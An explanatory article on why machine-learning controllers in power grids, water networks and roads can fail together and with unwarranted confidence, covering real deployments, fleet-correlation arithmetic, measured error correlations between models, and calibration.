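# Correlated and confidently wrong failures of machine-learning controllers in critical infrastructure

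## What learned controllers do in power, water and transport networks

Power grids, water networks and road systems depend on automatic controllers, which read measurements and adjust equipment many times a minute, mostly with nobody watching. Engineers wrote the rules for nearly all of them by hand. A learned controller instead uses a rule fitted to data or to a simulation. A few utilities and road agencies now run learned controllers on real equipment, and researchers have built many more that have run only in simulation.

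Learned controllers pose two risks that are most serious in combination. The first is correlated failure, meaning that units (such as pumps or vehicles) fail together more often than they would if each failed independently. All the units in a fleet, meaning those that run the same or closely related control software, can make the same mistake at the same moment. The second risk is that a controller can be confidently wrong, meaning that it makes an error while reporting high confidence or acting without any sign of uncertainty. Operators usually discover a fault because a device reports trouble or disagrees with its neighbours, but a shared and confident error produces neither signal. Conventional equipment can fail this way too, and much of the historical record concerns such equipment.

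### The feedback loop

A controller can keep a town's water tank at a target level, say four metres. A pressure sensor at the base measures the level, and the controller turns the difference between the target and the reading into a pump speed. The pump (the actuator) pushes water into the tank (the physical process), the level changes, and the sensor measures it again. This cycle is a feedback loop, and the rule that turns the controller's observations into actions is its policy. Grid control can follow the same pattern. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), a comparator computes the gap between the grid's state and its goal, and the controller does nothing while the gap is zero. When a gap opens, an agent, which can be rule-based or trained, picks the action.

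The commonest hand-tuned policy fits on one line:

pump speed change = K₁ × (present error) + K₂ × (accumulated error)

An engineer chooses the two constants. Suppose K₁ is 20 percentage points of pump speed per metre and K₂ is 4 points per metre-hour. If the tank is half a metre low, the controller raises the pump speed by 10 points at once. If the shortfall lasts two hours, the second term adds another 4. Anyone can work out on paper what this controller will do for any reading.

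An optimiser instead uses equations for the tank and pipes and a forecast of demand to compute the cheapest pump schedule that keeps the water level within limits. It carries out the first step, then repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. Its mistakes come from wrong equations or forecasts. Machine learning may produce the forecast even though the control rule is not learned, and vendors sell many such hybrids as AI.

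Training produces the third kind of policy. In imitation learning, an algorithm fits the policy to records of skilled operators' actions. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts the policy to earn more reward over time. The result is typically a neural network with thousands of fitted numbers or more, none of which has an individual meaning that an engineer could check.

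Learned control offers little advantage on a simple tank. *Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning* (2023) describes a policy trained in simulation and then tried on a real laboratory tank, with the stated aim of making learned control at least comparable to standard control. The case for learned control was stronger for managing acidity in a wastewater plant, a very nonlinear process where standard controllers fall short. A learned controller's skill can also be narrow. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recounts how a learned drone pilot beat the Swiss racing champion by half a second, then lost easily to human champions after a small change to the track.

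### Layers of control

Every network uses more than one control loop. Fast, simple layers protect equipment and people, while slower layers above them make operation more economical. The timescales below are approximate.

| Layer | Power grid | Water network | Road network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection (milliseconds to seconds) | Relays open breakers around a fault | Float switches stop pumps; relief valves release excess pressure | Conflict monitors force signals to flash if crossing directions both get green |
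| Local control (milliseconds to minutes) | Inverters and generator governors hold voltage and frequency | Local controllers run pumps and chemical dosing | Signal controllers step through phases; vehicles steer and brake |
| Supervision (seconds to hours) | Control rooms activate reserves and reroute power | Operators set target levels, pressures and doses | Traffic centres set speed limits and coordinate signals |
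| Scheduling (hours to days) | Planners commit generators and maintenance outages | Planners time pumping to demand and electricity prices | Planners prepare signal timings and lane closures |

Inverters are electronic devices that connect solar panels, batteries and some wind turbines to the grid. They matter for correlated failure because they are numerous and many run identical software.

Official guidance places machine learning at several of these levels. The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, wrote *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* with seven partner agencies. It describes some modern local controllers as running small pre-trained models for tasks such as load balancing or keeping a process in a known safe state. At higher levels, its examples are mostly models that warn operators of equipment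 trouble or recommend an action. It also says large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology. IEEE PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection* still lists neural-network detection of high-impedance faults among emerging applications in grid protection, the fastest layer. Such a fault can occur when a fallen line draws too little current to trip an ordinary relay.

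### Where learned components stand in 2026

Most machine learning in grid control rooms advises human operators. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes forecasts and recommendations for the Texas grid operator's staff. TenneT, which runs high-voltage networks in the Netherlands and Germany, has a *GridOptions tool* that proposes switching actions a day ahead to relieve overloaded lines. Britain's system operator, NESO, found tools of this type partly developed and operational at 13 transmission operators across Europe, Asia and the United States. In most cases, a support team runs the simulations and passes advice to the control room. NESO estimated that full automation would cost £50–100 million over several years. Many of these tools are optimisers, so the figure of 13 does not show how many operators use learned controllers.

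California's grid operator has gone further with language models, though still in an advisory role. In July 2025 its staff were testing four software agents one at a time, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. A year later the system was in production. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, a vendor's account by Khuhro, reports that it analyses more than 500 requests for next-day equipment outages in under eight minutes each night, and that human reviewers make the final decisions.

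The clearest example of a learned controller that sets targets for other controllers is in water treatment. In Drayton Valley, an Alberta town of about 8,000 people, software from the start-up RLCore adjusts chemical doses and how often filters are washed. Plant operators limit how far it can change these settings, as Hemmadi (2025) explains in *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world*. The pilot cut chemical use by 13% and the water wasted in filter washing by 15%, according to Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations*. The research institute Amii reports in *From Research to Reality* that the technology is active at three water and wastewater sites.

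RLCore's 2026 reinforcement learning tool for water systems starts from a year or two of plant records, runs on top of the existing control system and keeps adapting as new readings arrive. Its inventors let operators take manual control because operators know things the sensors do not show. In WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, one inventor gives the example of a football game that will increase the load. Reinforcement learning is less common elsewhere in the water sector. Smart Water Magazine's *When the plant learns to run itself* surveys the most sophisticated computer replicas of desalination plants and finds that none uses it.

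Systems that act without waiting for approval are rarer, and we can't tell what kind of controller one uses just because its operator calls it "AI". The Swiss grid operator Swissgrid has a tool that predicts the need for control energy (the power that corrects mismatches between supply and demand), picks the cheapest offers and activates them fully automatically while staff keep an overview. That description fits a learned forecast feeding an ordinary optimiser as well as it fits a learned policy. Saseendran (2026), in *Dubai's DEWA to deploy world's first AI virtual engineer for power network*, reports that Dubai's utility claims "autonomous turbine control" for an AI controller at its Jebel Ali plant, but the method is not clear from that phrase either. On the roads, learned software drives individual robotaxis with no driver aboard.

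The best-documented case of a learned policy acting alone on public infrastructure is a set of speed-limit signs on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 controllers along 17 miles of the highway, all of which share one set of policy parameters. Every 30 seconds, each controller reads traffic speed and density from two nearby radar sensors, and the limit chosen at the next sign downstream, then picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour. The researchers trained the policy with eight simulated signs on a seven-mile stretch, tested it on a simulation of the full westbound route, ran it on live data without letting it change the signs, and gave it control on March 8, 2024.

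Hand-written rules constrain the policy. One removes any choice that would make drivers slow by more than 10 miles per hour between neighbouring signs. Others keep the posted limit close to the actual traffic speed, enforce the legal maximum and smooth out a single high limit between two lower ones. Over six months and 34 million decisions, the signs showed the policy's choice unaltered 81% of the time westbound and 87% eastbound. The researchers' headline figure of 98% excludes the six signs in each direction with a legal maximum below 70. The policy was trained as if all signs were alike, so in light traffic it proposes 70 at these signs too, and a rule lowers the limit. Even with those signs excluded, the eastbound figure falls to about 87% at peak hours, mainly because the rule on matching traffic speed changes the policy's choice more often.

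Three types of controller have been used to set motorway speed limits. The earlier I-24 system followed a hand-written rule that posted a limit close to the measured speed, and an algorithm based on a model of traffic shock waves has set limits on a Dutch motorway. Zhang and colleagues found that the learned I-24 system correctly warned drivers of slow traffic ahead 88.6% of the time, a 14% improvement on the rule-based one. They also report a 26% fall in the crash rate, but this is weaker evidence because the comparison is between different years, and other changes on the road could account for part of the fall.

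Most learned grid controllers still run in simulation. *RL2Grid* (2025) is a benchmark designed with the French, British and German grid operators RTE, National Grid ESO and 50Hertz, and popular learning methods struggle with the physical limits it includes. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), real-world use "remains limited", and policies trained on one grid often fail on another. For water, *Gym4ReaL* (2025) compares a learned pump controller with ordinary tank-level rules in a simulated town. *GVFs in the Real World* (2023) used a working drinking-water plant, but for prediction rather than control.

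These examples are not a complete count of learned controllers in use, and nobody appears to have one. RAND Europe is working with the UK's AI Security Institute to build a monitoring framework, using detailed evidence from energy and water and further analysis of food and telecommunications. *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* starts from the premise that there is "limited visibility" of where organisations deploy AI, how far they depend on it and whether they could recover from its failure. The evidence is fragmented across sectors, and no monitoring approach is widely adopted. The framework is meant to track exposure to AI, the sources of fragility and the maturity of safeguards.

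Companies' internal records may be no better. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Without that record, an investigator would struggle to tell a learned controller's error from a sensor fault, or one shared error from several unrelated ones. New York has audited its utilities' use of AI because of the risk in "growing dependency", according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

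### Random faults, systematic faults and the single-element rule

Safety engineers divide failures into two classes. One is the random hardware fault, in which a part wears out or breaks unpredictably, though at a measurable average rate. Duplicating the part works well against these faults. If two pumps fail independently and each is out of service 1% of the time, both are out together only 0.01% of the time.

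A systematic fault is a flaw in the design, software or settings. Every copy has it from the first day and fails whenever the triggering conditions arise, so a second identical copy adds no protection. Engineers guard against systematic faults with reviews, tests and backups of a different design.

The mistakes of a learned policy are systematic. Copies with the same parameters respond in the same way to the same inputs, apart from any deliberate randomness. A programmer can usually trace an ordinary software bug to a particular line and correct it, but a bad response in a neural network comes from many parameters at once, and its trigger may be a combination of measurements that no one thought to test.

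Grid operators follow the single-element rule, or N-1, which requires the system to keep running after the sudden loss of any one line, transformer or generator. Control rooms check this continually. According to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, American transmission operators and reliability coordinators must assess the state of the grid every 30 minutes, using software that simulates possible losses. Operators also keep generating or storage capacity ready to replace a sudden loss, and commonly size this operating reserve with the largest credible single loss in mind.

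Shared software strains the rule because one fault can disable a whole fleet rather than a single element. If each of 1,000 two-megawatt battery inverters has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dropping out in a given hour, and they fail independently, the average hourly loss is one inverter, or 2 megawatts, and the chance of losing more than ten in the same hour is about one in 100 million. If a single software fault causes all the failures, the average hourly loss is still 2 megawatts, but the fleet loses all 2,000 megawatts in one hour out of every 1,000, on average, and nothing in the others. Each inverter's reliability record looks the same in both cases. The difference is the error correlation (ρ), a measure of how strongly the errors of two units coincide, which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

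Real fleets of controllers fall somewhere between failing independently and failing all at once. Planners already allow for some multiple losses, such as two circuits on one tower, and conventional devices with identical firmware pose the same problem as learned controllers. Controllers that share software also need a shared trigger to fail together. Those on I-24 run the same policy but respond to traffic on different stretches of road, so they post different speed limits most of the time.

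Whether a controller is confident when it fails is separate from whether other controllers fail with it. A confidence score can be trusted only to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the controller is right, and many controllers give no score. Failures can therefore be shared or not, and confident or not, which gives four cases, illustrated here with invented examples.

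| Failure | Example | What can contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated and doubtful | One pump controller flags an odd level reading and hands over to a simpler, trusted controller | The handover itself, with neighbouring pumps as backup |
| Isolated and confident | One pump controller overfills its tank and reports normal operation | A separate float switch, or comparison with neighbouring units |
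| Shared and doubtful | During a flood, every dosing controller at a utility hands over to staff within the same hour | Staff and backups, if they can take on the whole fleet at once |
| Shared and confident | Every battery inverter with one software version charges during a power shortage and reports normal operation | Independent measurements, limits enforced from outside the software, or enough reserve for the whole fleet |

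The low-limit signs on I-24 are a small, real example of the last row. A learned controller proposes the same unlawful speed at up to twelve signs without indicating any uncertainty, and a one-line limit corrects it before drivers see it. The engineers could write that limit because they knew the legal maximum at every sign in advance.

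## How errors become shared across many units

Units fail together when they share a flaw and encounter the conditions that trigger it at the same time, or when something they all depend on goes wrong. The most obvious way for units to share a flaw is to run the same policy. Controllers from rival vendors can also share training data, a pretrained model, a live forecast or a cloud service, and buyers often can't tell which of these they share.

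### Routes to a shared error

Copies of one policy have the same weights, the fitted numbers inside a neural network, so they can all make the same mistakes. As with the signs on I-24, they make the same mistake together only when their observations are similar enough. Local sensors therefore make errors less correlated, but a heatwave or a regional voltage dip can put thousands of units in much the same state at once.

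Randomness in a policy's output gives limited protection against shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined repeated estimates of quantities from the same model. The estimates scattered independently around the model's typical answer to each question, but that typical answer was wrong. On three of the four data sets, 30 estimates from a typical model were equivalent to only about 1.1 independent estimates.

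Policies with different weights can still learn the same error from common training data or a common simulator. If a simulator omits valves sticking in the cold, every policy trained in it is likely to mishandle a sticking valve, whichever company trained it. A common training objective can also produce shared errors. A weather model that minimises squared error learns to output the average of the possible outcomes, which understates extremes. Many AI weather models have this objective. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI models that forecast a range of outcomes instead. Both beat the main European physics-based system on record heat, which suggests that the understated extremes came from the objective rather than from machine learning itself.

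Using different data, a different simulator or a different objective can keep units from sharing errors, but developers have to introduce these differences deliberately. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks have many equally accurate models that disagree on individual cases, and that standard training often fails to produce this variety by itself.

Products can also share errors because they were built on the same pretrained model, which can be hard to spot. Developers often take a large model trained by someone else and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples from their own task. A blind spot in the original model can survive in every product built on it. This probably matters more for driving software and control-room assistants than for a small pump-control policy trained from scratch. The only way to avoid this is to start from a different model,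 which requires knowing which model each product was built on. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

Controllers with nothing in common internally will still err together if they act on the same wrong live input, such as a weather forecast, a price or a map. Forecasts can themselves be confidently wrong. The European physics-based system runs an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points, and the spread between them indicates how uncertain the forecast is. Wessel and colleagues found that 39–45% of the local heat records set over land in 2022 were hotter than every member of that ensemble. For one of the AI models, the figure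 was 9–17%. Every utility that planned for the hottest member of the physics-based ensemble would have been underprepared for those records. A second forecast may not be fully independent, since most AI weather models still start from an estimate of the current atmosphere that a physics-based system produces.

A shared input can cause trouble even when no unit makes an error. Chargers that follow the same electricity price can all switch on in the same minute (see power grids below). A shared clock can also synchronize units. Hartmann, De Din and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Physical Systems on the Megawatt Scale*, examined a ripple that repeats exactly every minute in the frequency of nine grids. They traced it mainly to computers' backup batteries, which test themselves once a minute. On a German research campus, the units in two buildings drew extra power just after the start of every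 minute, week after week. A unit from another manufacturer in a third building drifted out of step, apparently because its software reset the starting point of the tests each day.

In the Nordic grid the ripple often exceeds 10 millihertz and regularly activates control reserves. The controllers are conventional and working as designed, so their behaviour is shared but involves no confident error. The drifting unit also suggests a simple remedy, giving each device its own random delay. *Functional role of synchronization* (2025) describes a related danger, that large numbers of controlled electric loads might synchronise and destabilise the grid unless engineers design against it. Delays don't address a wrong forecast or map. For that, a controller needs a second source or a check against its own sensors.

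An update sent to every unit can give them all the same new flaw overnight. Years of good service with the old version are weak evidence that the new one is reliable. Updates also remove accidental variety, because units that had been running several versions end up on the same one. A controller that keeps adapting to its own site, as RLCore's does at water plants, may instead come to behave differently from its copies. Releasing an update in stages reduces the risk of a shared failure, provided that the flaw is found before the last stage.

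Units that rely on a common cloud service for predictions, permissions or remote help can all lose it together, even if their control software is unrelated. A lost connection is easy to detect, so the units usually fail together without being confidently wrong, but the fallback may not cope with the whole fleet at once. The stoppage of robotaxis in Wuhan, described in the section on roads, is relevant here. A server that stays online and sends plausible but wrong instructions is more dangerous. Making each unit able to run safely on its own protects against both failures. A second cloud provider helps only if it doesn't depend on the same data centre or network as the first.

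Most fleets can come to share errors through several routes at the same time. Splitting a battery fleet between two vendors gives it two sets of model weights, but both halves may still rely on the same purchased forecast and respond to the same price.

### The arithmetic of a fleet

Suppose that each of N units fails with probability p, and that the error correlation between any two of them is ρ. Score each unit 1 if it fails and 0 if it works. One unit's score has a variance of p(1−p), and each pair adds a covariance of ρp(1−p), counted once in each direction. Adding these up over N units and N(N−1) ordered pairs gives:

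variance of the number failing = Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)ρ]

The average number of failures is Np whatever the value of ρ. Correlation changes only how the failures bunch together, and the square bracket is the factor by which it inflates the variance. Dividing N by the same factor gives the effective number of independent units:

effective number = N / [1 + (N−1)ρ]

This is the number of independent units whose failure rate would vary as much as the real fleet's. It approaches 1/ρ as N grows, so a fleet with a correlation of 0.01 never behaves like more than 100 independent units, however large it is.

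The formulas also cover cases between the independent and fully shared battery failures compared earlier. For example, a grid operator might call on 1,000 one-megawatt batteries when a power station trips, with each battery failing to respond to one call in 1,000. The expected loss is 1 MW per call whether or not the failures are shared. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) rises from about 1 MW if the batteries fail independently to about 32 MW if they share every failure, because each call then has a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing all 1,000 MW.

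Even small correlations matter. With ρ at 0.01, the standard deviation rises to 3.3 MW and the effective number of units falls from 1,000 to 91. With ρ at 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 MW and the effective number is about 10. An engineer who tested two batteries side by side would be very unlikely to notice a correlation of 0.01, because a given pair would fail together only about once in 91,000 calls.

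### Why the correlation does not fix the worst case

Fleets with the same p and ρ can still face very different worst cases, because ρ describes only pairs of units and a very large loss depends on how hundreds of them behave together.

In one fleet, the batteries fail independently of one another on 90% of calls. On the other 10%, they either all work or all fail, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure. The correlation between any two batteries' failures is exactly 0.1. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses the same construction to model teams of AI agents that share a base model. In another fleet, batteries fail only under a bad condition that arises on about one call in 101. Each battery then has about a 10% chance of failing, independently of the rest, and the correlation is again 0.1.

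| Fleet of 1,000 one-megawatt batteries | Expected loss | Standard deviation | Chance of losing more than 50 MW | Chance of losing all 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures (ρ = 0) | 1 MW | 1 MW | Negligible | Negligible |
| Occasional shared outcome (ρ = 0.1) | 1 MW | 10 MW | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Bad condition that disables about a tenth (ρ = 0.1) | 1 MW | 10 MW | 1 in 101 | Negligible |
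| Every failure shared (ρ = 1) | 1 MW | 32 MW | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

An operator with 50 MW to spare should be roughly 100 times as worried about the bad condition as about the shared outcome, while one with 500 MW to spare should worry only about the shared outcome. The operator can't tell from p and ρ which kind of fleet it has.

Banks face the same problem with loans that default together. *Model Risk in Credit Risk* (2019) considers a portfolio of 100 equal loans, each with a 1.7% chance of default and a correlation of 0.5 between any two. The number of defaults that the portfolio stays within 99% of the time can be anywhere from 1 to 93, depending on how the defaults combine. A standard statistical model fitted to the same default probability and correlation gives 57.

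Reliability engineers deal with this by modelling the shared causes directly. In a common-shock model, each unit can fail by itself, and occasional shocks hit all the units at once. Atwood (1980), in *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model*, developed ways to estimate one such model from failure records for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. When a shock arrives, every component has the same probability of failing. A software manual page, PTC's *Binomial Failure Rate Model*, adds a second type of shock that disables everything:

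chance that a unit fails = a + s × r + L

Here a is the chance that the unit fails by itself, s is the chance of a partial shock, r is the chance that a unit fails when a partial shock arrives, and L is the chance of a total shock.

The batteries could have a = 0.0005, s = 0.002, r = 0.2 and L = 0.0001. Each battery's failure probability is then a + sr + L = 0.001, the same as before. But about one call in 500 now loses around 200 MW, and one in 10,000 loses the full 1,000 MW. The correlation is 0.18, and nobody could work out those two scenarios from that figure alone.

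The terms also describe how units come to share an error. A bad forecast that affects only the batteries in one climate is a partial shock, while a faulty update to every unit is a total one. Estimating s and L is difficult because shocks are rare. Atwood also had to allow for records that don't show whether a single failed component broke by itself or was the only one to fail in a shock.

### Measured correlations between models

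Researchers have measured how often separately built models make the same errors, mostly with image classifiers and language models. None of the studies below tested infrastructure controllers, so their correlations are evidence that the routes exist, but not estimates of ρ for inverters or pumps. Controllers also differ from the tested models in that their actions change the conditions they measure next.

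In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) studied shared errors from the perspective of insurers, who care about many claims arriving together. They first trained different types of model on the same data. On California house prices, with 16,512 districts for training and 4,128 for testing, every pair of models had positively correlated errors. The correlations among random forests, boosted trees and a third flexible statistical method were above 0.7. On small photographs, the errors of two convolutional networks (neural networks designed for images) were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly correlated with those of the other model types. Using a different type of model can therefore reduce shared errors even when the data are the same, though how much depends on the task.

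They then trained eight copies of one type of model on the house prices, removing a different input from each. The errors of all eight were moderately to strongly correlated, most strongly among the models that kept location and income, the most informative inputs. Pump controllers that differ in minor sensors but rely on the same demand reading could make correlated errors in a similar way.

Li and colleagues' third experiment, on common pretrained models, is weaker evidence for simultaneous failure. They fine-tuned several pretrained models on several tasks and found that a good starting model tended to give low error rates on all of them. For instance, two image models called VGG beat two called ResNet on every data set. The quality of a pretrained model therefore carries over to the models fine-tuned from it, but the experiment doesn't show that two of those models fail at the same moment,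 because it compared average error rates on different test sets. To save computing time, they used only samples of the larger data sets and didn't tune the models for accuracy, and they limit their conclusions to the models and data they used.

Kim and colleagues tested 349 language models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another 14,042. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was 42% on the first set, compared with 12.7% if the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random, and 60% on the second, compared with 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after allowing for company and architecture. A buyer who wants both quality and diversity may therefore find that the best products from different vendors make the most similar errors.

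Later studies found similarly strong error correlations between models from different vendors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models judging 1,000 items were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

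The effect of exact copying is clearest in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), a study of markets where traders bet on which answer is right. Ten copies of a small language model traded on questions with two possible answers, and their errors had a correlation of 0.70. By the formula for the effective number, 10/(1 + 9 × 0.70), the ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 when the number of copies increased from 5 to 40. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy working alone (70.2%).

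Begin and colleagues also tried to reduce the correlation. Using models from different families lowered it to 0.40, which makes ten forecasters equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Making the output more random lowered it from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy, but adding still more randomness reduced accuracy by about seven percentage points. They traced much of the correlation to a late stage of training in which developers train a model to give answers that people prefer. In one pair of otherwise matching models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which may have inflated all these correlations.

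### Hard cases and the choice of baseline

All of these measurements compare real models with a hypothetical set of independent ones, so the result depends on how the researcher defines independence. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that earlier studies used too simple a baseline. Unrelated models will all do well on easy questions and badly on hard ones, and a baseline that ignores difficulty will count this as correlation. Garg also co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues.

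Suppose two unrelated controllers never fail in ordinary weather but each fail half the time in ice storms, which make up 10% of cases. Overall, each fails in 5% of cases. If their failures were independent, they would fail together in 0.25% of cases, but they fail together in 2.5%, which gives a correlation of 0.47. During ice storms alone, the correlation is zero.

Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two sets of multiple-choice results with a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. After they adjusted for difficulty, most of the apparent correlations shrank, and some became slightly negative. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can make any pattern of shared errors look independent, so a low correlation after adjustment does not prove that the errors are independent.

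Their second experiment shows why. The method infers a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, because nobody knows the difficulty in advance. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation almost disappeared, because the method attributed any error the models had in common to the question being hard. The correlation reappeared as they added models from other companies. In the larger and more varied data set, they also found two clusters that seemed to follow the models' origins better than their skills, which they take as a sign that some real sharing of errors remains.

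The same doubt applies to the evidence closest to infrastructure. In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) ran ten AI weather models with very different designs from 30 starting dates. About half of the variance in their errors was common to all ten models after one day, and about 60% after five days. If the errors had been independent, the share would have been about a tenth. Garg and colleagues attribute this mainly to the atmosphere's unpredictability. But the models had learned largely from the same reconstruction of past weather, and all began each forecast from the same data. The study left out physics-based models, which could have helped to show whether some days were difficult for every method or only for models trained this way.

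A grid operator can decide how much reserve to hold without settling this argument. The reserve must cover the capacity that drops out, and that amount is the same whether the batteries share a flaw or were all hit by the same ice storm. In the example of the two controllers, they fail together in 2.5% of cases under either explanation. Severe weather also tends to arrive when demand is high and other equipment is under strain, so the controllers may face a hard case when the network has the least spare capacity.

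The remedy depends on the cause. If one vendor's training left a gap, a second vendor with different data may fill it. If every controller fails in ice storms, a second vendor adds little, and the operator would do better to hold extra reserve when bad weather is forecast. Running a hand-written controller on the same cases can help distinguish the two causes, because if it handles a case that the learned controllers fail, the difficulty of the case doesn't fully explain the failure. A second vendor may still not fill a gap in training, since backups built by separate teams have a history of failing on the same inputs, as the section on redundancy explains.

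A clean record is only limited evidence that a mass failure is unlikely. If a fleet has answered 1,000 calls without one, the chance of total failure could still be as high as 0.3% per call at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the chance is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean calls, and every software update weakens the evidence from earlier calls. Until an operator has better evidence, the cautious way to apply the single-element rule is to count the largest group of units that share a policy, an update, a forecast or a server as one element.

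## Why a learned controller can be confident and wrong

A shared error is easier to contain if the units making it also signal uncertainty. Not every learned system can do this, and discussions of AI "confidence" often confuse three different outputs.

A classifier sorts its input into categories and attaches a score to its answer. A program that predicts whether a grid would remain stable after a fault might return "unstable, 0.93". A forecasting model can give a range, such as a 90% chance that tomorrow's peak demand falls between 410 and 450 megawatts. A policy usually gives only an action. It might set a pump to 70% of full speed without estimating the chance that 70% is a good choice.

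Some policies compute a probability for each action internally, but this is the chance that the policy will choose the action, not the chance that the action is right. For example, a policy that chooses among five speed limits and assigns 0.98 to one of them would pick that limit 98% of the time in the same situation. Training pushes the probability towards 1 when one action earns more reward than the others. A high probability is therefore weak evidence that the action is right in conditions that the training left out.

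### Measuring calibration

If a classifier is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this as:

probability that the answer is right, given confidence p = p, for every p from 0 to 1

The usual measure of how far a classifier falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

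ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

The table applies this to 1,000 invented judgments of grid stability.

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 | 58 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.98 | 700 | 644 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.042 |
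| All | 1,000 | 852 | | | 0.054 |

Even with an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.054, the model makes 56 errors in its 700 most confident answers, compared with the 14 expected from its scores. If staff checked only answers with scores below 0.9, they would miss all 56. Copies of a model also share its calibration errors, so a handover rule based on the score can fail at every site at once.

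The ECE can also hide failures in rare conditions. If ten of the 1,000 cases came from an ice storm and the classifier got all ten wrong at 0.98 confidence, they would add at most 0.01 to the ECE. A classifier can also be perfectly calibrated without being useful, for example if it ignores its input and always returns the long-run share of unstable cases.

For a forecaster, the equivalent measure is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated range. A 90% range should contain 90% of outcomes. A forecaster can get high coverage by giving very wide ranges, so coverage means little unless the width is also known.

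### Far from the training data

Many neural networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a classifier built this way assigns a probability close to 1 to one answer when its input is far from its training data in nearly any direction.

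1. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off. While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network only multiplies its inputs by constants and adds them up. Each category's score is then a linear function of the input.
2. A network with finitely many units has finitely many patterns. Each pattern applies in its own region of possible inputs, and a straight line that leaves one of these regions never re-enters it.
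3. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α traces a straight line outwards. The line can cross only finitely many regions, so it eventually stays in one for good. From there on, the score of category k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are fixed.
4. The gap between the top score and each of the others therefore grows in proportion to α. The softmax function turns scores into confidences by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total, so the confidence in the top category tends to 1.

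The exceptions are directions in which two categories' scores rise equally fast, which almost never happens in an ordinary trained network.

Suppose that when an input is multiplied by α, a classifier's score for "stable" exceeds its score for "unstable" by 0.4α. Its confidence is 60% when α is 1, 98% when α is 10 and 99.97% when α is 20. This increase comes only from extending a straight line, and no training example supports it. When Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise, the typical multiplier needed to reach 99.9% confidence ranged from 1.5 to 28, depending on the classifier's training images.

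The proof needs inputs that can grow without limit, and real sensors have a maximum reading. But when Hein and colleagues forced the scaled images back into the valid range of brightness, ordinary classifiers were still over 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them. The theorem doesn't show that the confident answer is wrong. A controller would be right to classify a tank as too full if it read nine metres and its limit was five. But a high confidence score no longer distinguishes a familiar case from a strange one. Some networks avoid this by basing their output on the distance to training examples, so that their confidence spreads evenly over the categories when an input is far from the data.

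The same geometry applies to a ReLU policy that outputs a pump speed. When α is large enough, the output changes linearly with α, so it rises or falls without limit unless the slope is zero. A pump can't go above full speed or below zero, so it stays at one end of its range. Designers often add a function that squeezes the output into the allowed range, but the pump still ends up at or near the limit.

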